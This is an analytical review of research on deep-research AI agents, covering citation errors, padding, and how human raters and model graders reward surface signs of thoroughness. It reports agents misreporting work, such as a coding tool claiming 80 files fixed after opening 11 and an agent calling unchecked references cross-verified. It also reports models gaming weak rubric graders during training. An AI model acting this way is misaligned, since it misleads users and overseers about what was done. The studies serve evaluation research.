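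*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions and let them search ten databases of papers, trials, drugs and genes. Only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations failed to lead to a record. Of the rest, 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, according to a model grader. The share was 10.6% with a grader from a different model family. Medical experts have not yet checked either figure.

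Jeong concludes that biomedical agents rarely fabricate citations. But PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so almost any plausible eight-digit number belongs to some paper. A model that recalls a number with some digits wrong will usually produce a working citation to an unrelated paper. If the agent had recently opened the right record, the correct number would have been in the text it was working from. A wrong number is therefore some evidence that the agent wrote it from memory, though it could also have mixed up two records it had retrieved.

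Agents also tended to stop using their tools on the hardest questions, which a reader who sees only the answer might not notice. For the model most prone to this, blocking the tools entirely barely changed its score. The difficulty may have led agents to stop searching, but stopping may also be part of what made these questions count as hard. Jeong defined the hardest questions as those that three open models had failed, and the scoring checklists require cited evidence.

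Agents sometimes fail to read a source for innocent reasons. *EMBERS* (2026), a study that traced the wrong answers of three open research agents to their earliest uncorrected errors, lists unreadable pages as a recurring defect. The agent finds a relevant page, but the page doesn't load or the software extracts only part of it. Many publishers block automated visitors, and even the OPPO team's checking software could not open some pages from Wiley and Taylor & Francis. The agent may still have the title and an excerpt from the search results, which is enough to write a citation. In an honest report, it would disclose that it had not been able to read the page.

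Agents often don't use the pages they open. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by meaning and counted a group as used if any passage in it supported one of the agent's claims. Even among the most relevant quarter of groups, agents left 74% of the large groups and 84% of the small ones unused. They relied mainly on what they found early in a run, even when later searches returned more relevant pages. A list of 100 pages consulted is therefore poor evidence that an agent considered 100 pages' worth of material, although an unused passage may still have been worth reading, and good researchers leave out most of what they read.

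The preference for large groups of passages with similar content can also mislead a reader who counts citations. If ten news stories are based on one press release, citing all ten makes a claim look better supported than it is. Agents are also more likely to leave out an equally relevant finding that appears on only one page. The difference between large and small groups was modest, but it appeared in all six agents.

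### Retrieving the survey they were asked to reconstruct

An agent could also rely on someone else's reading instead of doing its own. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on the topics of 72 published surveys of language-model research. Each agent received only a topic and had to find the important papers and sort them into categories. The researchers then compared the result with the expert-written survey. Because the surveys are online, an agent could have found the original and copied its reference list.

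The researchers checked the papers retrieved in all 504 runs and reported that agents had retrieved the source survey in 119 of them. The true number of runs must be lower, because Qwen's agent accounts for 77 of the 119 but ran only 72 times. The total seems to count matching titles, with more than one in some runs. The other six agents had 42 matches in 432 runs, so they retrieved the survey in at most about one run in ten.

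Zhang and colleagues point out that excluding the 119 matches doesn't change any agent's recall, the share of the survey's cited papers that the agent found. This would be true even if the agents had copied, because a survey is not on its own reference list. The recall scores are more informative. Qwen's agent had by far the most matches but found only 4.35% of the papers, and it would have found far more if it had routinely copied whole reference lists. The agent based on OpenAI's o3 had the fewest matches, four, and the highest recall, 20.92%.

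Agents may still have copied a few references or borrowed a survey's categories. The audit would also miss an agent that used the survey but left it out of its list, perhaps to hide the copying. A better test would compare the same agent's recall in runs with and without a match, and use the trace to check whether it had opened the survey. Starting research with an expert survey is sensible, but it becomes a problem if the agent cites the survey's references as though it had read them.

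### Work claimed but not done

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told *Fortune* about a user who gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The tool replied that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). This second-hand account of one session can't establish how often such things happen. It does show how much a log can add to a report, since the user would have had no reason to suspect a problem from the report alone.

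Research agents make similar claims. One agent in the OPPO team's collection, asked to find original studies of AI-based counselling, listed 24 references and stated that "all references have been cross-verified". Several of the links led nowhere, and some of the real papers were reviews or commentaries, which the task excluded. MiroFlow claimed to compare more than 25 tablet devices, but its tables covered 14. MiroThinker's report on power technologies mentioned a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates uncertainty by running a model many times with random inputs. The report gave no probability distributions, sampling procedure or confidence intervals, so nothing in it indicates that a simulation took place.

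OpenAI tested for this kind of behaviour by removing the images from questions about images. Its o3 model still answered 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5, released a few months later in 2025, did so 9% of the time. The drop suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem when a test exposes it. A skipped literature search can be harder to test for than a missing image, however, because it may leave no obvious gap in a report.

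Zhan and colleagues made 25 unanswerable questions that resemble research more closely. They took questions with known answers and changed a detail, such as a date, so that nothing satisfied all the conditions. The correct response was to report that there was no answer. Each agent had two attempts and received credit if either was right. Google's agent never gave the correct response, xAI's Grok gave it for 8% of the questions, and OpenAI's agent for 28%. The agents from Qwen and Salesforce gave it for 72% and 80%, but neither got any of the 25 answerable questions right. They seem to have given up quickly rather than recognised that a question had no answer.

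Pressure to save computing power may explain some of the skipped work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told *Fortune* that developers train models to solve problems without using too much of it. When users complained in 2026 that Claude Code had become lazy, Anthropic partly blamed an attempt to make the model more concise, according to Nolan. Such pressure could lead a tool to stop after 11 files, but it doesn't explain why the tool claimed to have finished all 80. The tool may have lost track of which files it had opened, or produced the kind of closing statement that usually follows such a task. Training may also have rewarded reports of success.

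### Padding and necessary length

One FINDER task required a report of at least 10,000 words on AI-generated material in schools. The open agent OpenManus introduced UNESCO and OECD policy guidance in its methods chapter, repeated it almost word for word under results, and used it again in the discussion. The OPPO team suggests that the agent recycled the guidance because it could not carry out real surveys or interviews. Padding accounted for only 2.51% of the failures in the team's count. It tended to appear in different reports from invented content, so agents may use one or the other to fill the same space.

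*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to score repetition, in which a model grader compares every pair of paragraphs in a report. A pair gets 4 if the paragraphs share no viewpoints, examples or expressions, and as low as 0 if they overlap heavily. The report's score is the average over all pairs, so a higher score means less repetition.

Four commercial agents were tested on 100 questions. The last column of the table shows each agent's average number of claim–citation pairs divided by its average report length.

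| Agent | Average length (tokens) | Redundancy score (4 = none) | Claim–citation pairs per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 | 19.8 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 | 21.3 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 | 15.8 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 | 8.5 |

Gemini's reports were the longest and most repetitive, and had the fewest cited claims for their length. Perplexity's were the shortest and least repetitive. With only four agents, this is weak evidence that length and repetition are correlated, and the averages don't show whether an agent's longer reports were more repetitive than its shorter ones.

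The scoring method can also hide a lot of repetition. Suppose a report has 40 paragraphs and makes ten of its points twice. A quarter of the paragraphs add nothing, but only 10 of the 780 possible pairs are repeats. If the grader gives each of these a 0 and every other pair a 4, the report still averages 3.95. Fan and colleagues also limited each report to 30 pairs to reduce computing costs, and a random sample of 30 would miss all ten repeats about two times in three. Gemini's 3.15 is therefore more likely to reflect mild overlap throughout its reports than a few duplicated passages.

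Padding can be irrelevant as well as repetitive. A report on what semaglutide costs could include a history of diabetes treatment that never repeats itself but doesn't help the reader. But some reports need to be long. A comparison of drug prices in 20 countries takes more space than a single price. Fan and colleagues argue that length should depend on the complexity of the question and how much information is available.

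By that standard, Qwen's reports look suspicious. Their lengths had a standard deviation of 778 tokens, only 14% of the average, compared with 47–62% for the other three agents. The 100 questions covered 12 subject areas and are unlikely to have needed such similar amounts of text, so Qwen's agent may have been writing to a target length. Consistent length doesn't prove padding, though, because Qwen's reports also had the most cited claims per 1,000 tokens and the highest rating for overall quality. The quality rating calls for some caution because the researchers tuned the grader's instructions on Qwen's reports, and several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

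A more direct test is to delete a passage and see whether the reader loses a fact, a qualification or a step in the argument. The OpenManus report discusses UNESCO guidance three times, and deleting two of those discussions would lose very little. It might also take the report below 10,000 words, so the person who set that minimum is partly responsible for the padding. Useful text without citations, such as an explanation of why two studies disagree, passes this test but would count against a report in the last column of the table.

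### Newer agents on the survey task

Most of the agents in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026. Zhang and colleagues also gave their survey task to three newer agents, this time with a neutral description of each topic. Their highest recall was 25.14%, compared with 20.92% among the original seven. The newer agents found more of the experts' papers mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision, the share of listed papers that the experts had also cited. Their best F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 19.74%, below the 24.41% of the agent based on o3. The comparison is rough because the topic descriptions differed.

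A paper the experts left out may still be relevant, since a survey has to be selective. But a reader who judged these agents by the length of their lists would have overestimated the improvement. An agent that lists more papers could also bury the important findings among minor ones, even if every source in its report is real and every claim is supported.

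## What human raters and model graders reward

If assistants optimize for appearance, the people and programs that judge their reports must reward signs of thoroughness for their own sake. To test this, researchers have analysed large collections of votes comparing answers and have run experiments that change only those signs. The votes are closer to the data that developers use in post-training, but an answer with more citations usually differs from its rival in other ways too, so the experiments are better evidence about causes.

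### Citations and readers' trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Participants read answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some saw the answer alone, and others saw the same answer with reference links. Participants then rated the answers on seven-point scales for accuracy, completeness and three other qualities.

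Adding links to an answer raised participants' trust in it and their willingness to share it. Valid links had no more effect on either rating than broken or invented ones. Since the answers did not change, the links must have caused the extra trust. The effect was larger among participants with less education.

Another part of the experiment suggests that honesty about uncertainty can make people trust an assistant less. Some participants saw answers with passages highlighted in colour to show how confident the model was in them. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the answer, whether it marked high or low confidence. A sentence admitting a gap in the evidence may not have the same effect as highlighting, but a developer who trained on ratings like these would have little reason to expect them to reward candour.

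In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller trial in which 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. The researchers, not ChatGPT, chose the citations by searching Google for pages that matched each answer. For some participants, they substituted pages from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, but random citations raised trust less than relevant ones.

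Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Whether an answer has a citation may therefore matter more than how many it has, at least in three-sentence answers. The results are probably less certain than reported, because the main comparison treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each participant gave ten.

Participants could see a cited page's address by moving the mouse over the citation's number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 did this at least once. They tended to put less trust in the answers they checked, although they may have been suspicious already. Seeing the addresses could also explain why random citations did worse than relevant ones here, while invalid links did as well as valid ones in Li and Aral's experiment. An address taken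 from someone else's question on another topic looks wrong at a glance, but an invented link can look right until someone clicks on it.

Both experiments date from 2024 and used short answers. They show that a citation can raise trust even when it doesn't support the claim, but they don't measure how much a fortieth citation raises trust in a long report.

### Votes on pairs of answers

Search Arena is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and vote for the answer they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 12,000 votes from March to May 2025. They used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into ratings, and added features of the answers to it. The chance that answer A beats answer B is

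P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (s_A − s_B) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models that wrote the answers. Each x is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as length, and each β is a coefficient estimated from the votes. If the models are equally strong and the answers have the same features, z is 0 and each answer has a 50% chance of winning the vote. The analysis rescales the differences, so one unit of x is a typical gap between two answers (roughly a standard deviation), not one word or one citation.

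The table shows the chance of winning for an answer that is one unit ahead on a single feature and otherwise equal.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |

A typical number of extra irrelevant citations helped an answer with voters about as much as a typical number of extra supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, perhaps because voters noticed them or because there were too few to measure an effect. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users.

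The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from only about 800 conversations, and the "irrelevant" label covers more than unrelated sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to label each citation as supporting, contradicting or completely irrelevant. Among the citations labelled irrelevant, Miroyan and colleagues found some tangential sources and some claims that differed subtly from what the page said. Voters would have had to read the page closely to notice these problems. The result may therefore reflect how seldom voters check citations rather than a preference for bad ones.

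Length could also explain part of the result. Answers that make more claims usually have more citations of every kind, and Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated the effects of length and citations in separate equations. The estimated effect of irrelevant citations may therefore include some of the effect of length.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. The strength term accounts for a model's average quality but not for the quality of a particular answer. If a model writes a longer answer when it has found more useful material, voters who prefer that answer may be responding to the material. For example, a version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that took in more search results won 63.9% of its contests, against 57.6% for the version that took in fewer. It also wrote longer answers and cited more sources, so its success could have come from better information,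 from looking more thorough, or from both.

Other results suggest that voters considered more than length and citation count. For simple factual questions, the coefficient for length was less than half as large (0.156, or a 54% chance of winning). The number of citations had no significant effect when users asked for practical guidance and the largest effect when they asked for analysis. Models that reason step by step before answering cited fewer sources than comparable models but still tended to win more often.

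On a companion site for general chat, the organisers also matched Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search against the same model without it, and removed the citations to avoid biasing the vote. The version with search won 143 contests and lost 156, with 245 ties. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, the version without search lost to models with search by 126 to 90. The visible citations may explain the difference, but the questions and opponents also differed. A fair test would show everyone the same answers and hide the citations from half of the voters.

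### Researchers comparing scientific answers

Researchers who compare scientific answers seem to want fewer citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a platform where 102 researchers judged pairs of answers to scientific questions. Their equation has the same logistic form as the one for Search Arena, but it estimates the effects of length, citations and content together and allows for differences between models, subjects and question types.

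Hou and colleagues report each effect as the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when it is one standard deviation ahead on that feature. More varied citations raised the chance by 1.8 points, while more citations overall lowered it by 3.5. Length had no significant effect (−1.2 points, with a margin of error from −3.4 to +1.0). On the same scale, the Search Arena results are about +5 points for citations and +8 for length.

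To measure variety, Hou and colleagues use the Shannon index,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has an index of 2. An answer that cites the same four papers three times each also has an index of 2, but it has three times as many citations. Other things being equal, the SciArena results favour the first answer.

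This definition explains part of the conflict with Search Arena, where Miroyan and colleagues counted the sources each answer cited. An answer that cites more sources usually scores higher on both of Hou and colleagues' measures, so the penalty for extra citations and the bonus for variety partly cancel out. An answer one standard deviation higher on both would still have a net loss of nearly 2 points on SciArena. The two studies therefore disagree even after allowing for the definition, though by less than their headline results suggest.

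The judges and the answers also differed in several ways:

- **Expertise.** SciArena's judges were researchers, who may recognise a string of references that adds nothing. Search Arena was open to anyone.
- **Access to sources.** SciArena's judges could consult the cited papers. Search Arena's users could presumably follow links too, but nobody asked them to assess the sources.
- **Retrieved documents.** On SciArena, both models received the same papers to work from. An answer with more citations had not searched more widely. On Search Arena, it might have done.
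- **Statistical controls.** Hou and colleagues held length and content constant when they estimated the effect of citations.

The shared documents are probably the most important difference. When both answers draw on the same papers, extra citations aren't a sign of better searching, so a voter has less reason to value them. Clutter may also matter, because SciArena's answers name authors and years in the text, and four such references in a row make a sentence hard to read. To find out how much expertise matters, researchers would have to show both groups the same pairs.

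A second dataset in the same study gives partial support. In 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, 31 annotators who had or were working towards PhDs also preferred varied citations (+11.7 points) and fewer citations in total (−6.5 points, barely significant). These answers used numbered references, so clutter from authors' names can't fully explain the preference for fewer citations. But here the preference for variety was the stronger of the two, so annotators would usually favor an answer with more sources, as on Search Arena.

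The ResearchQA annotators also strongly preferred longer answers, by 21.4 points per standard deviation, so we can't say that experts as a group ignore length. But all 169 comparisons were between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the equation didn't account for which model wrote each answer. If one model's answers were both longer and better, the measured effect of length would include the effect of quality.

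Neither dataset can show whether experts prefer an answer with citations to one without. Hou and colleagues kept only SciArena pairs in which both answers had at least one citation.

### Model graders on the same answers

Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four openly available models and asked them to assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations. The models could not open the sources. Three were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3). The fourth, Skywork-Critic, is a reward model, trained specifically to judge answers.

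The table shows the SciArena results in percentage points per standard deviation. Parentheses mark effects that are not statistically significant.

| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| Length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
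| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

Three of the four graders favoured longer answers on a platform where the researchers had no clear preference about length. None favoured more citations, and Skywork strongly penalised them. A model trained to score well with Skywork would have an incentive to cite less, which could be as bad for readers as an incentive to pad the bibliography.

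Most of the graders' effects are larger than the researchers', but this alone doesn't show that the graders are more biased. People's votes contain a lot of noise, which makes every effect look smaller. Noise is a weaker explanation for the length result, because the researchers' estimate was slightly negative.

Telling the graders to ignore length made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues added that instruction to the prompt, and each grader made the same choice as before at least 97% of the time.

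On ResearchQA, the graders also missed mismatches between an answer's citations and its reference list. Some answers had a numbered citation with no matching entry, or an entry that the text never cited. An answer lost 10.1 points with the human annotators for each standard deviation increase in such mismatches, but the increase had no significant effect on any of the four graders. A grader can catch these mismatches by comparing the text with the list, without access to the sources.

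Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text alone. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered the graders' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to a different paper, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the change was significant for only two graders. The graders therefore responded to some reference errors but largely missed the mismatched links, which a reader could find with one click.

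Every grader reacted more to a wrong past year in a reference than to a future year, even though a future year is obviously impossible. The graders may have remembered when some of the papers came out. If so, they would be better at spotting errors in references to famous papers than at spotting an invented paper with a sensible title, which this experiment did not test.

### Filler and formatting

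The analyses of votes can't fully separate length from useful content, because a longer answer usually contains more. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate them using pairs of answers to 50 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer to each question, then a longer version that elaborated without adding facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. A fair grader should call such a pair a tie or prefer the shorter answer.

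Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a positive score indicates a preference for length. The control paired 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, with versions that software had cut to about 40% of that length. In these pairs, the longer answer really was more complete.

| Grader | Preference for the longer answer (filler pairs) | Correct choice (truncated pairs) |
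|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer version. The other scores are less certain, because with 50 pairs the margin of error can be as large as ±0.28. Claude's score of −0.12 is a difference of six pairs, too few to establish the preference for concise answers that Soumik attributes to it.

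A grader that always chose the longer answer would get every truncated pair in the control right. The graders' success on these pairs therefore doesn't support Soumik's argument that their preference for expanded answers can't come from length alone. The control is more useful for Claude and GPT-4o, which had no clear preference for filler, because it shows that they could recognise a more complete answer.

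In 16 of the 50 filler pairs, the version that was supposed to be expanded with filler came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by their actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer.

The preference for length persisted under better prompts. When Soumik prompted the graders to score five criteria and reason step by step, and ran each comparison in both orders, GPT-4o's length-preference score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. On a separate set of questions, the same change raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%. A developer who chose this prompt because it matched human preferences better might also have gotten a grader that favored longer answers more.

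Formatting had a larger effect than filler. Soumik presented the same content in two versions, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for the formatted version was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. This preference was generally strongest for mathematics, coding and factual questions, and weakest for creative writing.

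Formatting can make technical material easier to use, so some preference for it is reasonable. To see how much, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five model graders chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. Two people are too few to set a standard, especially as they agreed only about half the time, but their disagreement suggests that the choice was closer for human readers than for most of the graders.

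### What DeepResearch Bench's quality score leaves out

Deep research reports are far longer than the answers in these tests, and developers usually compare them on benchmarks. One of the best known is DeepResearch Bench, the set of 100 questions that supplied many of the reports in the link-checking study. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, describe how its model grader scores quality on four dimensions:

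- comprehensiveness, or whether the report covers the main areas of the topic
- insight, or how deeply it analyses causes, effects and trends
- instruction following, or whether it answers the question
- readability, or whether it has a clear structure and fluent language

For each question, the grader decides how much weight each dimension should have and writes detailed criteria for it. It scores the agent's report and a high-quality reference report on these criteria, and combines the results as

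final score = report's score / (report's score + reference's score).

A report as good as the reference gets 0.5, usually written as 50. For a question about how the richest governments invest, one agent's report scored 55.34 and a report from Google's agent scored 47.98. The underlying scores, calculated back from these, were about 24% above the reference's for the first report and about 8% below it for the second. The formula reduces fairly large differences in judged quality to a few points.

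The four dimensions don't cover whether the cited sources exist or support the report's claims. The benchmark measures citations separately and doesn't include that measure in the quality score. An agent could therefore rank first for quality while inventing more links than any other agent. Google's agent, which had the highest rate of invented links in the link-checking study (13.3%), would not automatically lose quality points for them. A report might even score higher on comprehensiveness by using a nonexistent source to cover a subtopic.

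Measuring quality and citation accuracy separately is reasonable, since a combined score would hide which of them had improved. The danger is that a developer or buyer looks only at the quality ranking, or that a training reward is based only on the quality score.

### How graders go wrong on long reports

Liu and colleagues used these quality scores, along with rubric scores from a second benchmark, to test other graders. They assembled 331 groups of two to four reports on the same question. PhD students and researchers with PhDs checked the rankings and removed any groups they couldn't agree on. Each grader then had to pick the best report or rank the whole group.

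General-purpose language models judged reports much more accurately than reward models that return only a number. When comparing two reports, the best general-purpose models were right about 90% of the time, while the best number-only reward model was right 68% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy, 91.9%, but this figure calls for some caution because the model had helped score some of the reports at an early stage. Removing the web addresses from the reports barely changed either kind of grader's accuracy. This gives no sign that long lists of links misled the graders, but it also suggests that the graders made little use of the links.

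Graders who scored one report at a time gave most reports an 80 or an 85, so they often failed to separate good reports from mediocre ones. They identified the better of two reports 24.8 percentage points less often on average when they scored each separately than when they saw both together. Training often requires a score for a single report, which is one reason developers turn to rubric rewards.

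Liu and colleagues then examined why graders chose the wrong report. They studied 52 wrong judgements that three models made on 20 hand-picked hard cases.

| Type of error | Wrong judgements | Share of the 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the reports on criteria outside the rubric | 33 | 63.5% |
| Mistook a true fact for an invention | 4 | 7.7% |
| Overlooked or excused missing or fictional references | 4 | 7.7% |
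| Mistook length, structure or formatting for quality | 4 | 7.7% |
| Other (no reasoning given) | 7 | 13.5% |

Liu and colleagues had a language model classify every wrong judgement by the three graders. Citation blindness accounted for 8.8% of these errors and length or formatting for 5.5%. These are shares of errors, not of all judgements, so they don't measure how often a grader overlooks a bad citation. The three graders were wrong on about one pair in five. If the same shares apply to pairs, citation blindness caused errors in less than 2% of these judgements and length or formatting in about 1%.

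The figure for length is low partly because Liu and colleagues used only groups of reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other, which gave a grader little opportunity to prefer the longer one. Their example of length bias is a pair that this limit should have excluded, since one report was four times as long as the other. Both answered a question about how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method for sending data between AI tools. The shorter report cited the official specification, while the longer one took its performance figures from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 chose the longer report and praised its diagrams, code samples and clear headings.

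In the example of citation blindness, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two reports on how neural networks can keep learning. One had 40 real references and the other had none, though it mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and a paper in *Nature Communications*. Gemini preferred the report without references for being specific, "even if the specific citations are not real". It had considered that the sources might be invented and did not treat this as a serious fault, so access to the web would not have corrected its judgement.

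Graders can also penalise accurate reports. Two reports on Chinese films gave the correct box-office total for *Ne Zha 2*, about $2.1 billion. Qwen3 misread the Chinese unit for a hundred million as a billion and labelled the figure a fabrication, but only in one of the reports. Like Gemini's mistake about Obsidian Bases, this error shows that a surprising but true finding can lower a report's score.

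The largest category of error is the hardest to interpret, because some of the graders' "mistakes" seem reasonable. One question asked whether reinforcement learning or imitation of a larger model is the better way to train a small one. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why imitation works better. The report that won under the rubric explained this, but its 21 references were repeatedly to one model and one blog. The losing report drew on 32 different sources, some recent. All three graders chose it, citing its newer sources and concrete test results. Liu and colleagues count this as an error because the rubric awarded no points for sourcing, but a reader who wanted a well-sourced report might have agreed with the graders.

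*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, a benchmark that compares model graders' judgements with those of experts. It covers research reports, scientific surveys, fiction and other long texts, averaging over 9,000 tokens. The best of 32 combinations of model and method agreed with the experts 67% of the time. A rubric raised average agreement from 55% to 71% on reports from DeepResearch Bench, but only from 42% to 48% on a new set of reports in their original document format. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because graders had to match the experts' ties exactly.

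In one case from this benchmark, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of its molecules is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covered general topics such as software commands, and only a few sentences addressed the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that the grader rewarded broad coverage rather than an answer to the question. They chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it can't show how common such failures are or that length alone caused this one.

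Their broader analysis found that longer texts are not always harder to grade. Accuracy fell with length for scientific surveys and the new research reports, but some graders did better on longer pieces of creative writing. These results don't show whether graders prefer longer texts, since a grader can make more mistakes on long reports without favouring them.

Soumik's filler results may also not apply to long texts. Soumik found almost no tendency to favour whichever of two identical short answers came first. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two systematic reviews, the graders contradicted their earlier choice in 21–56% of pairs. Soumik's graders could call identical answers a tie, which made it easier to look consistent, but a bias that is small in answers of 200 words may still be large in reports of several thousand. GPT-4o's indifference to filler, for example, may not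 hold at that length.

### Which signs earn marks on their own

Only some of these studies varied a sign of thoroughness while keeping the substance fixed. In those studies, ordinary readers reward citations, including ones that do not support the answer. Four of Soumik's five graders reward headings and lists, and at least two reward filler. The evidence from votes is weaker but also suggests that length helps. Longer answers did better on Search Arena and with three of Hou and colleagues' four graders.

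The evidence on the number of citations conflicts. Search Arena's users favoured answers with more citations, researchers rating answers in SciArena favoured fewer, and participants in Ding and colleagues' trial trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Some model graders were unaffected by extra citations, while others marked answers down for them. Some judges do prefer long bibliographies, but we don't know which judges shaped Google's agent, so it would be premature to attribute its 113 links per question to that preference.

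Evidence on whether experts prefer longer answers is also mixed. The researchers in SciArena showed no clear preference, while the annotators in ResearchQA showed a strong one. Experts who do prefer longer answers may want the extra material rather than the length itself.

These disagreements make it easier to test whether training on judges' scores produces the signs of thoroughness. If it does, models trained with different judges should overproduce different signs. A model trained on Search Arena votes should write longer answers and cite more sources, while one trained on Skywork's scores should cite fewer. If both models produced the same long bibliographies, imitation of scholarly writing would be the better explanation.

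## How training against rubrics produces longer, fuller-looking answers

Several research groups have trained models on rubric scores and compared their answers before and after, which is the kind of evidence the third test requires. Most of these models were small and answered medical or science questions without searching the web. The results are therefore better evidence of what rubric scores reward than of how a full research agent behaves.

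### One round of training

Each training question comes with a rubric, which the model usually doesn't see. The model writes several answers, and a grader marks whether each answer meets each criterion. Software combines the marks into a single score per answer and compares it with the group's average. It then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

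Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the score as

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The sum Σ₊ covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things the answer should have. The sum Σ₋ covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults. An answer earns points for including what the rubric asks for and for avoiding the faults it lists, so R always lies between 0 and 1.

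Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to ten criteria, nine for things to include and one for avoiding false statements. A short answer that includes five of the nine things and makes no false statements scores 0.6. A padded answer that includes eight but gets a fact wrong scores 0.8. If the model wrote three short answers and one padded one, the average would be 0.65, and training would make the padded answer more likely and the short ones less likely.

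The adjustment applies to the whole answer, so it makes the false statement more likely along with the eight useful points. A second false statement would not lower the score further, because the answer has already lost its point for accuracy. The short answer would score higher only if accuracy were worth more than three of the other criteria combined, or over a quarter of the total weight.

### What a weak grader lets through

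Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, in four runs, one for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and grader (the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and mostly erred by giving too much credit.

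The weak grader's scores rose steeply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. To measure how much of the apparent progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training grader had started to mark as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. They define

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

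With the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The problem also appeared in larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, whose rates in medicine started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A grader that makes random mistakes will newly credit some criteria by accident even if the model has learned nothing, so the starting rate of 39% does not measure hacking. Random mistakes are a weaker explanation for the rise, though part of it would occur because real improvements ran out and mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining newly credited criteria.

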